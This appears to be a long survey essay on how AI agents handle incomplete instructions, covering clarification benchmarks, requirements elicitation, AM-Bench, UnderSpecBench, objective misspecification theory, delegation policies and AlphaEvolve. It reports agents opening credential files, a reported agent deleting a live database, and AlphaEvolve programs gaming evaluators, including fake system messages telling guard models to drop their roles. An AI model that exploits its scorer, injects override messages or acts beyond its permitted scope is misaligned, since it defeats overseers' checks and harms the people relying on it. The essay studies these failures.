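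With these values, the agent should ask which condition the user means whenever its best guess has less than an 87.5% chance of being right. If a doctor might act on the wrong report and harm a patient, so that a wrong report is worth −30 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 97.5%. The main advantage of this method over a fixed confidence threshold is that it adjusts to the stakes. An agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask whether an action is allowed, though a wrong guess there may be impossible to undo.

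Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate the probabilities. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without needing any tuning, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative.

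It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. With accurate probabilities, it should not score below 0 on average, because the rule allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model's probabilities were probably wrong, since Dong and colleagues found them less reliable for diagnosis than for animals.

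The experiments also gave the agent much of what a research agent would have to work out for itself. The agent knew that the answer was one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases, whereas a research agent has no list of everything the user might have meant. It also chose from questions prepared in advance and knew the exact cost of each one.

### Why agents rarely ask

Agents may sometimes notice a gap in a question and not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, when there are several films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models almost always did so without asking anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous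 questions.

The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking for clarification is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. GPT-4.1 labeled 76% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 52% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so its questions are little evidence that it noticed the ambiguity. The prompt also told the models to answer directly. The models are old, although the more recent GPT-5.4 asked in fewer than a fifth of its runs on Wen and colleagues' most incomplete questions.

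When Su and Cardie gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages, the rate of clarifying questions mostly fell further. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. The models seem to have treated useful text as a sign that the question was answerable. Research agents collect such text all the time, so they may become less likely to ask clarifying questions as their work goes on.

Su and Cardie blame training, which rewards models for answers that human raters find helpful. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that leading coding agents solve complex tasks when the instructions are complete, but their performance collapses when details are missing. They attribute this to poor judgement about when to ask for help. They say existing benchmarks share the bias in training and miss the problem because they supply detailed instructions and reward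 only correct results.

If training discourages agents from asking questions, different training might encourage them, but rewarding every question would produce many pointless ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes rewarding a question according to how much its answer raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. If that probability starts at 20%, a question whose answer raises it to 80% earns a large reward, and one whose answer raises it to 22% earns almost nothing. Without such a signal, models tend to ask safe, generic questions. The method needs training examples where the true goal is already known, and these are easier to get for booking a flight than for open-ended research.

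An agent must also recognise whether it can fill a gap by searching or needs to ask the user. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested 18 leading models on a similar distinction, whether uncertainty comes from the question or from the model's own lack of knowledge. Even the best models struggled to tell the two apart, and models that scored well on answering questions did not always score well on this. Reinforcement learning made two small models better at the distinction without making their answers less accurate.

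Models also tend to underestimate how much information they need. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* tested models on logic puzzles with hidden variables. The models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing, and their estimates got worse as more variables were hidden. An agent with this fault might ask one sensible question and then start work with several gaps left.

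### Interviews by people and by models

Software analysts have interviewed customers for decades, and researchers have compared interviews with other ways of finding out what people want. In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) concluded that interviews were among the most effective techniques, preferably structured ones, with questions prepared beforehand. Asking people to sort cards, rank items or think aloud tended to work less well. Oscar Dieste and Natalia Juristo's *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011) found only 30 usable empirical studies among 564 publications. Together, those studies tested 43 techniques.

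In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies and again favoured interviews in most situations. They noted that interviews can take more effort for what they yield than card sorting or laddering. In laddering, which people also use to draw out expert judgement, an analyst arranges what someone says into a hierarchy. The three reviews rely on largely the same studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Most of the original experiments had never been repeated, and Davis and colleagues called their own findings preliminary.

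Davis and colleagues found no sign that experienced analysts did better at eliciting requirements. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2024) later reported that in familiar domains, general professional experience and experience of writing software seemed to make analysts less effective. In unfamiliar domains, no kind of experience made any difference. If that holds for research, where much of the subject matter is unfamiliar, general interviewing skill may not help an agent much.

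Language models have so far been poor interviewers. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model interviews a simulated customer who wants a website. Each of the 101 scenarios starts with a short request, such as a site for searching for stocks and generating reports. The requests leave out 632 requirements in total, such as what a report should contain. Another language model plays the customer and reveals a requirement only when the interviewer asks about it. The interviewer may ask one question at a time, for up to 20 turns.

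DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements, the most of any of the seven models. The others uncovered between 8% and 19%. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns in almost every interview but found only 13%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8%. When the models reasoned step by step before each question, they asked useful questions earlier and mostly finished sooner, but they did not reliably find more requirements, and DeepSeek's share fell from 32% to 19%.

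Results were worst for visual style, such as layout and colours. DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered 48% of the requirements about how users interact with the site and 46% of those about its content, but only about 1% of those about style. No other model did better on style, and most found less than 1%. The customer could easily have answered a question about colours, but the models hardly ever asked one, presumably because nothing in the request hinted at the subject. For a research report, the equivalent requirements might be its length or how much its readers already know.

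These figures have some limitations. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with real people and found that the simulated customer usually, but not always, revealed a requirement when the real one had. The list of hidden requirements was fixed, so an interviewer got no credit for a good question about anything else. Nobody tested human interviewers on the same scenarios, so it is unclear how much better a person would do. Human interviewers also make mistakes, and *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) works from a list of 14 common ones, including failing to draw out tacit knowledge and failing to consider alternatives.

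Models may ask better questions when they have a structure to follow, as people seem to. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that models left to chat freely tend to ask generic questions early on and miss unstated requirements. It addresses this by guiding the model's questions with an ontology, an organised map of the kinds of requirement that tend to come up. Jin and colleagues recommend the same approach. A deep research agent could start with the three categories from Wen and colleagues' logs, checking each request for scope, terminology and preferences before it searches.

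### Inferring what people did not say

An agent can also look for missing requirements in things people have already said, without taking more of their time. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) tried this at eSentire, a cybersecurity company, in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*. Their system, LENS, read transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, in which employees described their work and what slowed it down. It first listed the stated requirements, then combined the transcripts with a description of the company's software to suggest requirements that nobody had stated.

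In one interview, staff explained that they assessed security analysts by having someone listen to recordings of the analysts' calls, which took two hours per analyst each month. LENS suggested transcribing and screening the calls automatically, although nobody in the excerpt had asked for that.

At its best setting, LENS found all the stated requirements, and 73% of the items it listed were real requirements. Most of its errors came from treating a complaint about manual work as a request to automate it. But Sivakumar and colleagues chose the best of four settings using the same transcripts they tested LENS on, and at the other three settings between 41% and 64% of the listed items were real.

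The system also produced 104 unstated requirements. Two experts at the company judged that, on average, 75% of these would save time, though they agreed with each other only moderately. In about half of their comments, the experts complained that the suggestions lacked technical detail, and in others they pointed out that the company's tools could not do what LENS proposed.

The experts rated each idea on time saved, novelty and feasibility, so these results show that a model can produce useful suggestions from an interview, but not that it can discover what people want. An analyst might strongly object to software that screens every call, however much time it saves the team leader. Sivakumar and colleagues accept that their definition of an unstated requirement should also cover whether stakeholders would find it acceptable, and somebody still has to ask stakeholders to find that out.

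The person checking a suggestion must also know enough to reject a bad one. In Mircea and colleagues' study of reworded requirements, the ten experienced participants reported six of the seven errors, and the other sixteen reported one. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is worrying for research agents, whose users often know little about the subject.

### Questions nobody thinks to ask

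An agent can use questions to learn only what it has some reason to ask about. Suppose the agent with the tranexamic acid question never thinks of tonsillectomies. It assigns a 97% chance to coughing up blood and 3% to nosebleeds, so it expects a report written now to be worth 9.76 points. Asking which of the two the user means would gain 0.24 points, but 1 point would be deducted for asking. The agent therefore writes its report, which is worth 2 points. It has followed the rule correctly, but the rule can't account for a possibility missing from the agent's list.

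An open question such as "What do you need this for?" might have brought out the tonsillectomy, because the user can mention something the agent hasn't considered. But it is hard to estimate beforehand how useful such a question will be when the agent cannot list the possible answers, so Dong and colleagues restricted their agent to closed questions. A checklist partly avoids this problem. An agent that always asks which patients a medical question concerns will find out about the tonsillectomy without having thought of it, though a checklist covers only the kinds of gap that someone has met before.

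Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's searches could also indicate that a question is incomplete, if a high share of the search terms comes from the model's training and few come from the user or retrieved documents. An agent could monitor that share and stop to ask the user when it rises, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

The user must also be able to answer the agent's questions. Someone who writes "a fungus" because they don't know the name of the species cannot supply it when asked. Many of the details in Wen and colleagues' logs may also have been unknown to the junior researchers at first. They wrote their final queries after reading at least one report, and may have learned a technical term from it or realised only then which population they cared about. The logs don't show which details the researchers already knew but left out and which they learned along the way.

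If users had learned what they wanted only by reading the first report, asking them at the start would have achieved little. The first report served as a prototype, although a slow and expensive one. A research agent might do better to spend a few minutes on a rough page that lists the likely readings of the question, with a short answer to each, and let the user choose between them before it writes a full report.

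## Agents that are not told what they must not do

When a deep research agent misreads a question, the user can throw the report away. Other agents can change files, place orders or run equipment, and their mistakes may be harder to undo. Users usually describe the result they want from such an agent, but they are less likely to mention non-functional requirements, such as which files it should not open or which steps need someone's approval.

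### Finished work that breaks the rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when part of a task description is unclear or absent. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, included setting permissions on a shared folder and finding meeting times across time zones. Each task had one version with full information and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The team ran each of five models three times on every version in each of four harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for a total of 20,160 runs.

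A run counted as successful only if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required output and carried out the required steps. It was compliant if the agent kept to the restrictions in the full version of the task, even when it had received a version without them.

| Information given | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
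| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents seldom finished when they were not given a goal, but they rarely broke a rule. When they were not told the constraints, they finished as often as before, but every run that finished had broken at least one rule.

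In one task, agents wrote a report on a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve of these reports across two harnesses, half with full information and half with ambiguous constraints, and all twelve were byte-for-byte identical. In five of the twelve runs, the agent had broken an access rule, which someone who looked only at the output would probably not have noticed.

Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when the constraints were missing. Nobody answered them, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. This raised the estimated success rate by about 15 percentage points for unclear or missing goals and by about 3 points for constraints.

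The estimate is generous because it assumes that any request, whatever its subject, brings back all the missing information, and it ignores rules the agent broke before asking. The gain for constraints is small because agents asked in very few of the runs where constraints were missing. In the runs where they did ask, the estimated success rate is 65%.

### Scoring agents on rules they never saw

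Huang and colleagues scored agents on rules they had withheld. This is unfair as a judgement of the agents, and the wording of the meeting task makes it more so. In the full version, the request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool's description warns that the packet exposes credentials and is not needed. The version with missing constraints omits both the prohibition and the warning. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and describes the packet only as the complete validation packet for the task. An agent that opens it is following its instructions, and a careful human assistant might well do the same.

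The team's guidelines for writing the tasks allow similar encouragement elsewhere, so this condition tests more than the effect of leaving out a prohibition. All 20 combinations of model and harness had a success rate of exactly zero. This suggests that the score depends more on the test's design than on how carefully any agent behaved, so it is poor evidence that agents are reckless.

But a requirement holds whether or not anyone wrote it down. If an agent exposes a company's passwords, the company has a problem even if nobody told the agent not to. So the score is a reasonable measure of whether the people concerned got what they needed. It also shows that the 98.7% compliance came from rules spelled out in the request and the tool descriptions, since agents showed little caution of their own when that text was removed.

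The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test. For the meeting task, it still prohibits retrieving clearly secret material, but its tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of submitting the work. Compliance in this condition was 46.6% across all tasks. An agent might still have to open a packet to discover that it contained credentials. A better test of judgement would measure what the agent did next, because the compliance score does not distinguish an agent that stops and tells the user from one that carries on.

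### Commands without a clear target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. It describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly had a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The user had meant the agent to stay in staging, but the instruction did not enforce this.

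Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. The team wrote each task in 32 ways, which gave 2,208 prompts. The prompts differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Five combinations of model and harness ran every prompt without needing approval for individual actions.

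In runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but the share of all runs was between 27% and 46%.

The wording of the target mattered most. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs if the prompt named a unique object, but in only 8.6% if it used the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread.

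Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. If several branches fit the description, the agent can see them and ask which one the user means. A warning that the system is live signals danger but doesn't point to any missing fact, so it prompts no question. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The team changed only the wording of the prompts, not the simulated system, so an agent that inspected the system would have found no extra sign of danger. Two of the three models were small, and larger models may be more careful.

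Both studies found that the harness affects how often a model asks the user questions. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and in 10.5% in another, perhaps because the first has an explicit tool for asking the user. In AM-Bench, across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in one harness and 3.0% in another. Developers can therefore probably make agents ask more often without retraining the model, though this won't necessarily make the questions better.

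### Why a vague constraint is better than none

Agents in AM-Bench succeeded in 33.7% of runs with ambiguous constraints and in none with missing ones. They asked questions in 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints, hardly more than the 4.9% with missing ones. In the interviews that Ferrari and colleagues staged, by contrast, vague wording helped by prompting questions.

The vague constraint seems to have helped because agents could obey it without asking. "Do not retrieve clearly secret material" doesn't specify whether a profile counts as secret, but an agent that interprets the rule cautiously will leave the profile alone. An agent that never receives the rule has no such instruction to interpret. Some of the gap must also come from the encouragement that Huang and colleagues added to the version without the constraint, so the benefit of a vague rule is probably smaller than the measured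 gap.

An agent also has no reason to ask about an omitted constraint it hasn't thought of. A missing goal usually keeps the agent from finishing, so the user finds out at once. But work that violates an unstated constraint still arrives on time and looks right, so the user learns of the violation only from the logs or from the harm it causes.

Huang and colleagues advise users to state constraints first, then the result they want, then the inputs. This order seems right for someone with two minutes to write a request, because a clumsy sentence about what the agent should leave alone is likely to be more useful than a polished description of the output.

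### Objectives that leave out part of what people value

Researchers studied omitted requirements before anyone delegated work to language-model agents, mostly assuming an agent that maximises a numerical objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete objective does harm.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent eventually cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. The person gives the agent an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the agent optimizes it as far as it can.

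Let U(s) be the person's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 describe the states that are physically possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the person eventually ends up below any level of utility one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold:

- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
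- At least one attribute that the objective leaves out can fall far enough.

Suppose a laboratory's utility is x + y, where x is the number of extra experiments it runs each day and y is its safety margin. Each extra experiment leaves less time for checks than the one before, so the highest possible safety margin for a given x is y = 10 − x²/10. The laboratory tells its agent only to maximise x.

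| Extra experiments, x | Safety margin, y | Utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

At first, the agent makes the laboratory better off by increasing x. At x = 5, the loss of safety from a further small increase equals the benefit, and beyond that the loss is greater. Nothing in the agent's objective changes at x = 5, so it keeps increasing x.

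Leaving an attribute out of the objective becomes harmful when the trade gets steadily worse and the omitted attribute has a long way to fall. Both conditions matter. If an automatic cut-out keeps the safety margin from falling below 5, the agent has to stop at about 7.1 extra experiments. Utility is then about 12.1, higher than at the start, even though the objective omits safety. If every extra experiment instead reduced safety by exactly half a point, utility would be 10 + x/2 and would rise with each experiment.

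Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. The agent could leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but then it has to know what those attributes are. In the example, it also could not add any experiments, because the laboratory already has the largest possible safety margin at x = 0. Alternatively, the person could revise the objective as the work proceeds, and would presumably stop the agent or add safety to the objective near x = 5. Their guarantee for this remedy requires an agent that doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

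The theorem doesn't explain the AM-Bench results, since those agents opened a file that sounded useful rather than pushing an objective to an extreme. Agents that exploit the program that scores them, discussed in the next section, fit the theorem's model more closely.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that the earlier model covers only objectives that ignore some attributes completely. An objective might instead respond to every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues found conditions under which such objectives can be catastrophic too.

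They also give a simpler example, in which an agent controls two railway switches and so can choose between four arrangements. It values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. The agent's objective could pass a test of average agreement, because it matches people's values for 75% of the arrangements, but the agent will still cause a crash. The example does not show how likely training is to produce such an objective.

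Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that is safe for a very capable agent must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. A designer can fix any particular failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The result depends on strong assumptions, including that knowing the value of one kind of outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People's values are presumably more regular than that. In the same model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something useful, much as the cut-out did in the laboratory.

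A milder remedy is to have the agent assume that its objective may overrate unfamiliar results. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), such pessimistic adjustments can reduce the harm from optimising a flawed objective too hard.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An agent could also reason about why its instructions leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent treat the objective it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

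In one example, a designer, Alice, builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes the objective literally, it may drive through the lava.

The alternative starts from an assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a given objective if it leads to good behaviour, by her real standards, in the environment she was thinking of:

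P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in that environment. β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. The robot combines this with a prior over what Alice might want, using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true objective.

Alice's environment contained no lava, so V is the same whether she loves lava, hates it or doesn't care. The robot therefore learns nothing about her attitude to lava from her objective. It does learn a lot about her attitude to grass, because she would have written a different objective if she had felt differently about grass.

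The robot must then act cautiously on its uncertainty. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 10 steps. The robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20 points. On average the direct route scores −6 and the detour scores −10, so a robot that maximises its average score drives into the lava. In the worst case, however, the direct route scores −26. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score, which is the detour.

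In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate sensor reading for each kind of terrain. It did worse when it relied on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sorted all terrain into those three types before the robot reasoned about Alice, so the robot had more trouble working out which objectives fitted the behaviour she wanted and how uncertain to be about them.

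The method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be an important next step. Avoiding the unfamiliar is a serious drawback in a research agent, which people use largely to find things they did not anticipate. The method also fails if the possibilities the robot considers do not include the true objective or something close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states a further assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true objective. That may be true of Alice and lava, but it is doubtful when the person setting the goal has not yet worked out what would count as success.

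The underlying idea still applies to written instructions. Someone who tells an agent to use any validation material that looks useful is probably imagining harmless files. An agent that opens a file and finds passwords is in a situation the writer did not have in mind, so the instruction is no longer good evidence that it should continue. Marklund and colleagues' result gives agents another reason to keep some doubt about their objectives, because the result applies to agents that maximise a fixed objective, whether it was written by hand or learned from data.

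### A delegation policy for a laboratory agent

A more direct approach is to write the constraints down before the agent starts. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes adding an Agentic Delegation Policy to the usual specification. This document records what the agent may do, who supervises it and when it has to hand control back. The paper argues that developers currently scatter these decisions across prompts, tool settings and code, where nobody reviews them as requirements.

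Before writing the policy, a team should check that it needs an agent. Arora and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, whether people could set the steps in advance, whether anyone can measure progress, and how much the agent has to improve on the existing method. The search for a cheaper catalyst from the first section would probably justify an agent, because each result changes which candidate is worth trying next. If the chemist only wanted prices for ten known catalysts, an ordinary script would be enough.

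The policy has six parts. For a catalyst agent with access to scientific databases, a computing cluster, an ordering system and a synthesis robot, five of them might read as follows:

| Part | Possible entries for the catalyst agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Lower the catalyst cost per tonne of product without reducing yield or purity. Only a measured result counts as a find. Stop after 40 syntheses or two weeks, or if repeated tests of the current catalyst disagree by more than 5%. Report near misses. |
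| Information and memory | Trust the laboratory's own measurements over suppliers' data, and suppliers' data over calculations. Keep failed recipes for later projects. Delete a partner company's confidential recipes when the project ends. |
| Coordination | Ask the chemist about any candidate that misses one target but is much better on another. Report new hazards to the safety officer. If nobody replies within two hours, put the equipment in its safe state and wait. |
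| Assurance | Log every file the agent opens and every command it sends to the robot. Before the first real run, test it with a paper that contains a hidden instruction and with a request to exceed a temperature limit. |
| Evolution | Repeat these tests whenever the model, the tools or the robot changes. Keep the previous version ready. Review the policy after every incident. |

The remaining part, authority, has three tiers:

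| Tier | What it means | Catalyst agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent may act without review | Search published papers, run calculations within a fixed budget, read this project's instrument logs |
| Advisory | The agent may propose the action, but a person must approve it | Order reagents, start a synthesis, run the robot overnight, open another group's data |
| Prohibited | The agent may never do it, whatever anyone instructs | Disable a safety interlock, exceed the reactor's temperature limit, alter raw data, send unpublished results outside the laboratory |

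Arora and colleagues give read-only operations as an example of the autonomous tier. The AM-Bench results suggest this is too permissive, because agents in the meeting and log tasks broke the rules by reading material such as packets of credentials. The catalyst agent's policy therefore has to specify what the agent may read without approval, and the table limits this to published papers and its own project's logs.

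The advisory tier relies on people reading what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Many are no doubt harmless, but a chemist who has approved thirty routine syntheses in a row may not look closely at the next one. Approving routine work in batches would help by making individual requests rare enough to get attention.

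Written instructions are a weak safeguard for the prohibited tier, because a harness can drop them from the model's context and a model can ignore them. Where possible, the equipment should block the action. If the reactor's controller cannot heat past its limit, the agent cannot overheat the reactor even if it forgets the rule. Arora and colleagues say that software can already enforce some parts of a policy, such as lists of permitted tools and points where the agent must wait for approval. Turning a whole policy into working controls is still a research problem.

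*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) proposes a similar document, a job description for agents, based on the same condition linking specification, domain assumptions and requirements. Park assumes that requests will be incomplete and has the system add company rules and technical manuals to each one just before the agent acts. The chemist would then not have to repeat the laboratory's rules in every request, as long as somebody had written them down. Arora and colleagues point out that Park's framework lacks graded authority and rules about memory. Park illustrates the framework only with conceptual case studies.

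### Hazards that nobody can list

A delegation policy contains only the prohibitions its writers thought of. The chemist will remember the temperature limit but may forget the reactor's hot spot. The safety officer, the purchasing department and the technicians who maintain the robot would each add different ones, so all of them should see a draft. But none of them can add a prohibition about a toxic breakdown product that nobody has observed.

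Actions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent may be allowed to clean a line with bleach and to rinse it with acid, but doing one straight after the other can release chlorine gas. Arora and colleagues' coordination rules can forbid combinations of tools, but somebody has to recognise each dangerous combination first, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of actions. Discoveries raise the same problem, since a policy written for known catalysts may not give useful guidance on handling a new material.

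A laboratory can partly protect itself by putting every unlisted action in the advisory tier, so that the agent has to ask before doing anything the writers did not foresee. This takes time, and it works only if the agent recognises that an action is not on the list. It also does not protect against a listed action that has become dangerous for a new reason.

Nobody has yet tested the policy in practice. Arora and colleagues developed it with advice from two senior practitioners and illustrated it with two invented systems, one for discharging hospital patients and one for reviewing code. They name trials on real systems as the next step. Running AM-Bench with a policy attached would test little, because it would roughly recreate the full-information version, in which agents already complied in 98.7% of runs. A more informative trial would have several laboratories write policies, run their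 agents for a year, and count how many of the resulting incidents involved something no policy covered.

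## AlphaEvolve and requirements learned from wrong answers

When an agent controls a reactor, the delegation policy has to be right before the agent starts, because one mistake can injure someone. Wrong answers in pure mathematics waste only computing time, so a mathematician can let an agent return bad results and learn from them what the instructions left out. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues including Terence Tao (2025) describe doing this, mostly without having planned to. They tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures along with its successes.

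### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve looks for mathematical objects that score well on some measure, such as a dense packing or a graph with few triangles. The researcher supplies a prompt that describes the problem and an evaluator, a program that scores each candidate with a number. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the programs with the highest scores are used in the next round.

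In most of the experiments, these programs were search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and was scored on what it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. For some problems the team wanted a program that worked at every size, so the evaluator ran each program on many sizes and averaged the results.

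Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. It did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt.

AlphaEvolve's specification is its evaluator, but the requirement is to produce an object that a mathematician would accept. Selection depends only on the evaluator, so if a program can raise its score by violating the requirement, its descendants will probably take over the population, much as the theorem on omitted attributes would suggest.

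### Impossible scores

This happened on the first problem the team tried. A function of a given total size is compared with copies of itself shifted by anything from 0 to 1, and the problem is to find how large the smallest overlap can be. The evaluator estimated the relevant integrals numerically, from the function's values at a limited number of points. Such an estimate is much too high for a function with spikes at just those points, for example. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing some highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. The team did not return to the problem, but they say that next time they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

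Another problem concerns triangles in graphs. A graph's edge density is the share of its pairs of vertices that are joined by an edge, and its triangle density is the share of its triples of vertices in which all three pairs are joined. Alexander Razborov had already proved how low the triangle density can go for each edge density, so the team was testing whether AlphaEvolve could find a known answer. They asked it for 100 graphs, plotted each one by its two densities, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and told AlphaEvolve to make the area under the lines as small as possible. The area came out smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, even though no graph can fall below that curve.

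The mistake was using straight lines. A graph with edge density 1/2 can be triangle-free, but one with edge density 2/3 must have a triangle density of at least 2/9. At the midpoint, 7/12, the straight line gives a minimum triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111, while Razborov's formula gives about 0.119 because his curve bulges upwards there. The evaluator was therefore giving credit for graphs that cannot exist, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points to get as much of this credit as it could.

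To close the gap, the team used the fact that the minimum triangle density never falls as edge density rises, and never rises more than three times as fast. The graph at edge density 1/2 therefore shows that the minimum at 7/12 is at most 3 × 1/12, or 0.25, and the graph at 2/3 shows that it is at most 0.222. The new evaluator used the lower of these limits until AlphaEvolve supplied a graph that established a lower one. The score could then no longer beat the true optimum, and AlphaEvolve converged on the right curve.

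The repair works because it resolves any uncertainty in the evaluation against the agent. The team did the same in a problem about the largest sofa that fits round the corners of a corridor, where the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that it could show stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Tao's blog post on the study also describes conservative scoring of such approximations. In a problem about infinite cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could let the agent exploit rounding errors, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a cube with sides of length 100.

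Two experiments put cheap language models inside the evaluator. In one, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could ask simple questions, at a penalty, of a model that knew the function but had instructions never to reveal it. The programs came to phrase their questions in ways that sometimes led the model to quote the function in its reply, for instance while explaining whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. The team then allowed only "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model often answered wrongly.

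The other experiment was a logic puzzle with a maximum prize of $110, in which models played three guards, some of whom lie. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Rewording the questions raised this to $94. Later versions of the strategy earned the full $110 by sending the guards fake system messages that told them to drop their roles and tell the truth. The evaluator had marked down a correct answer, and the search made up the difference by cheating. The paper reports no fix. Blocking the fake messages would not have been enough, since the guards would still have misunderstood honest questions.

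### Prototyping

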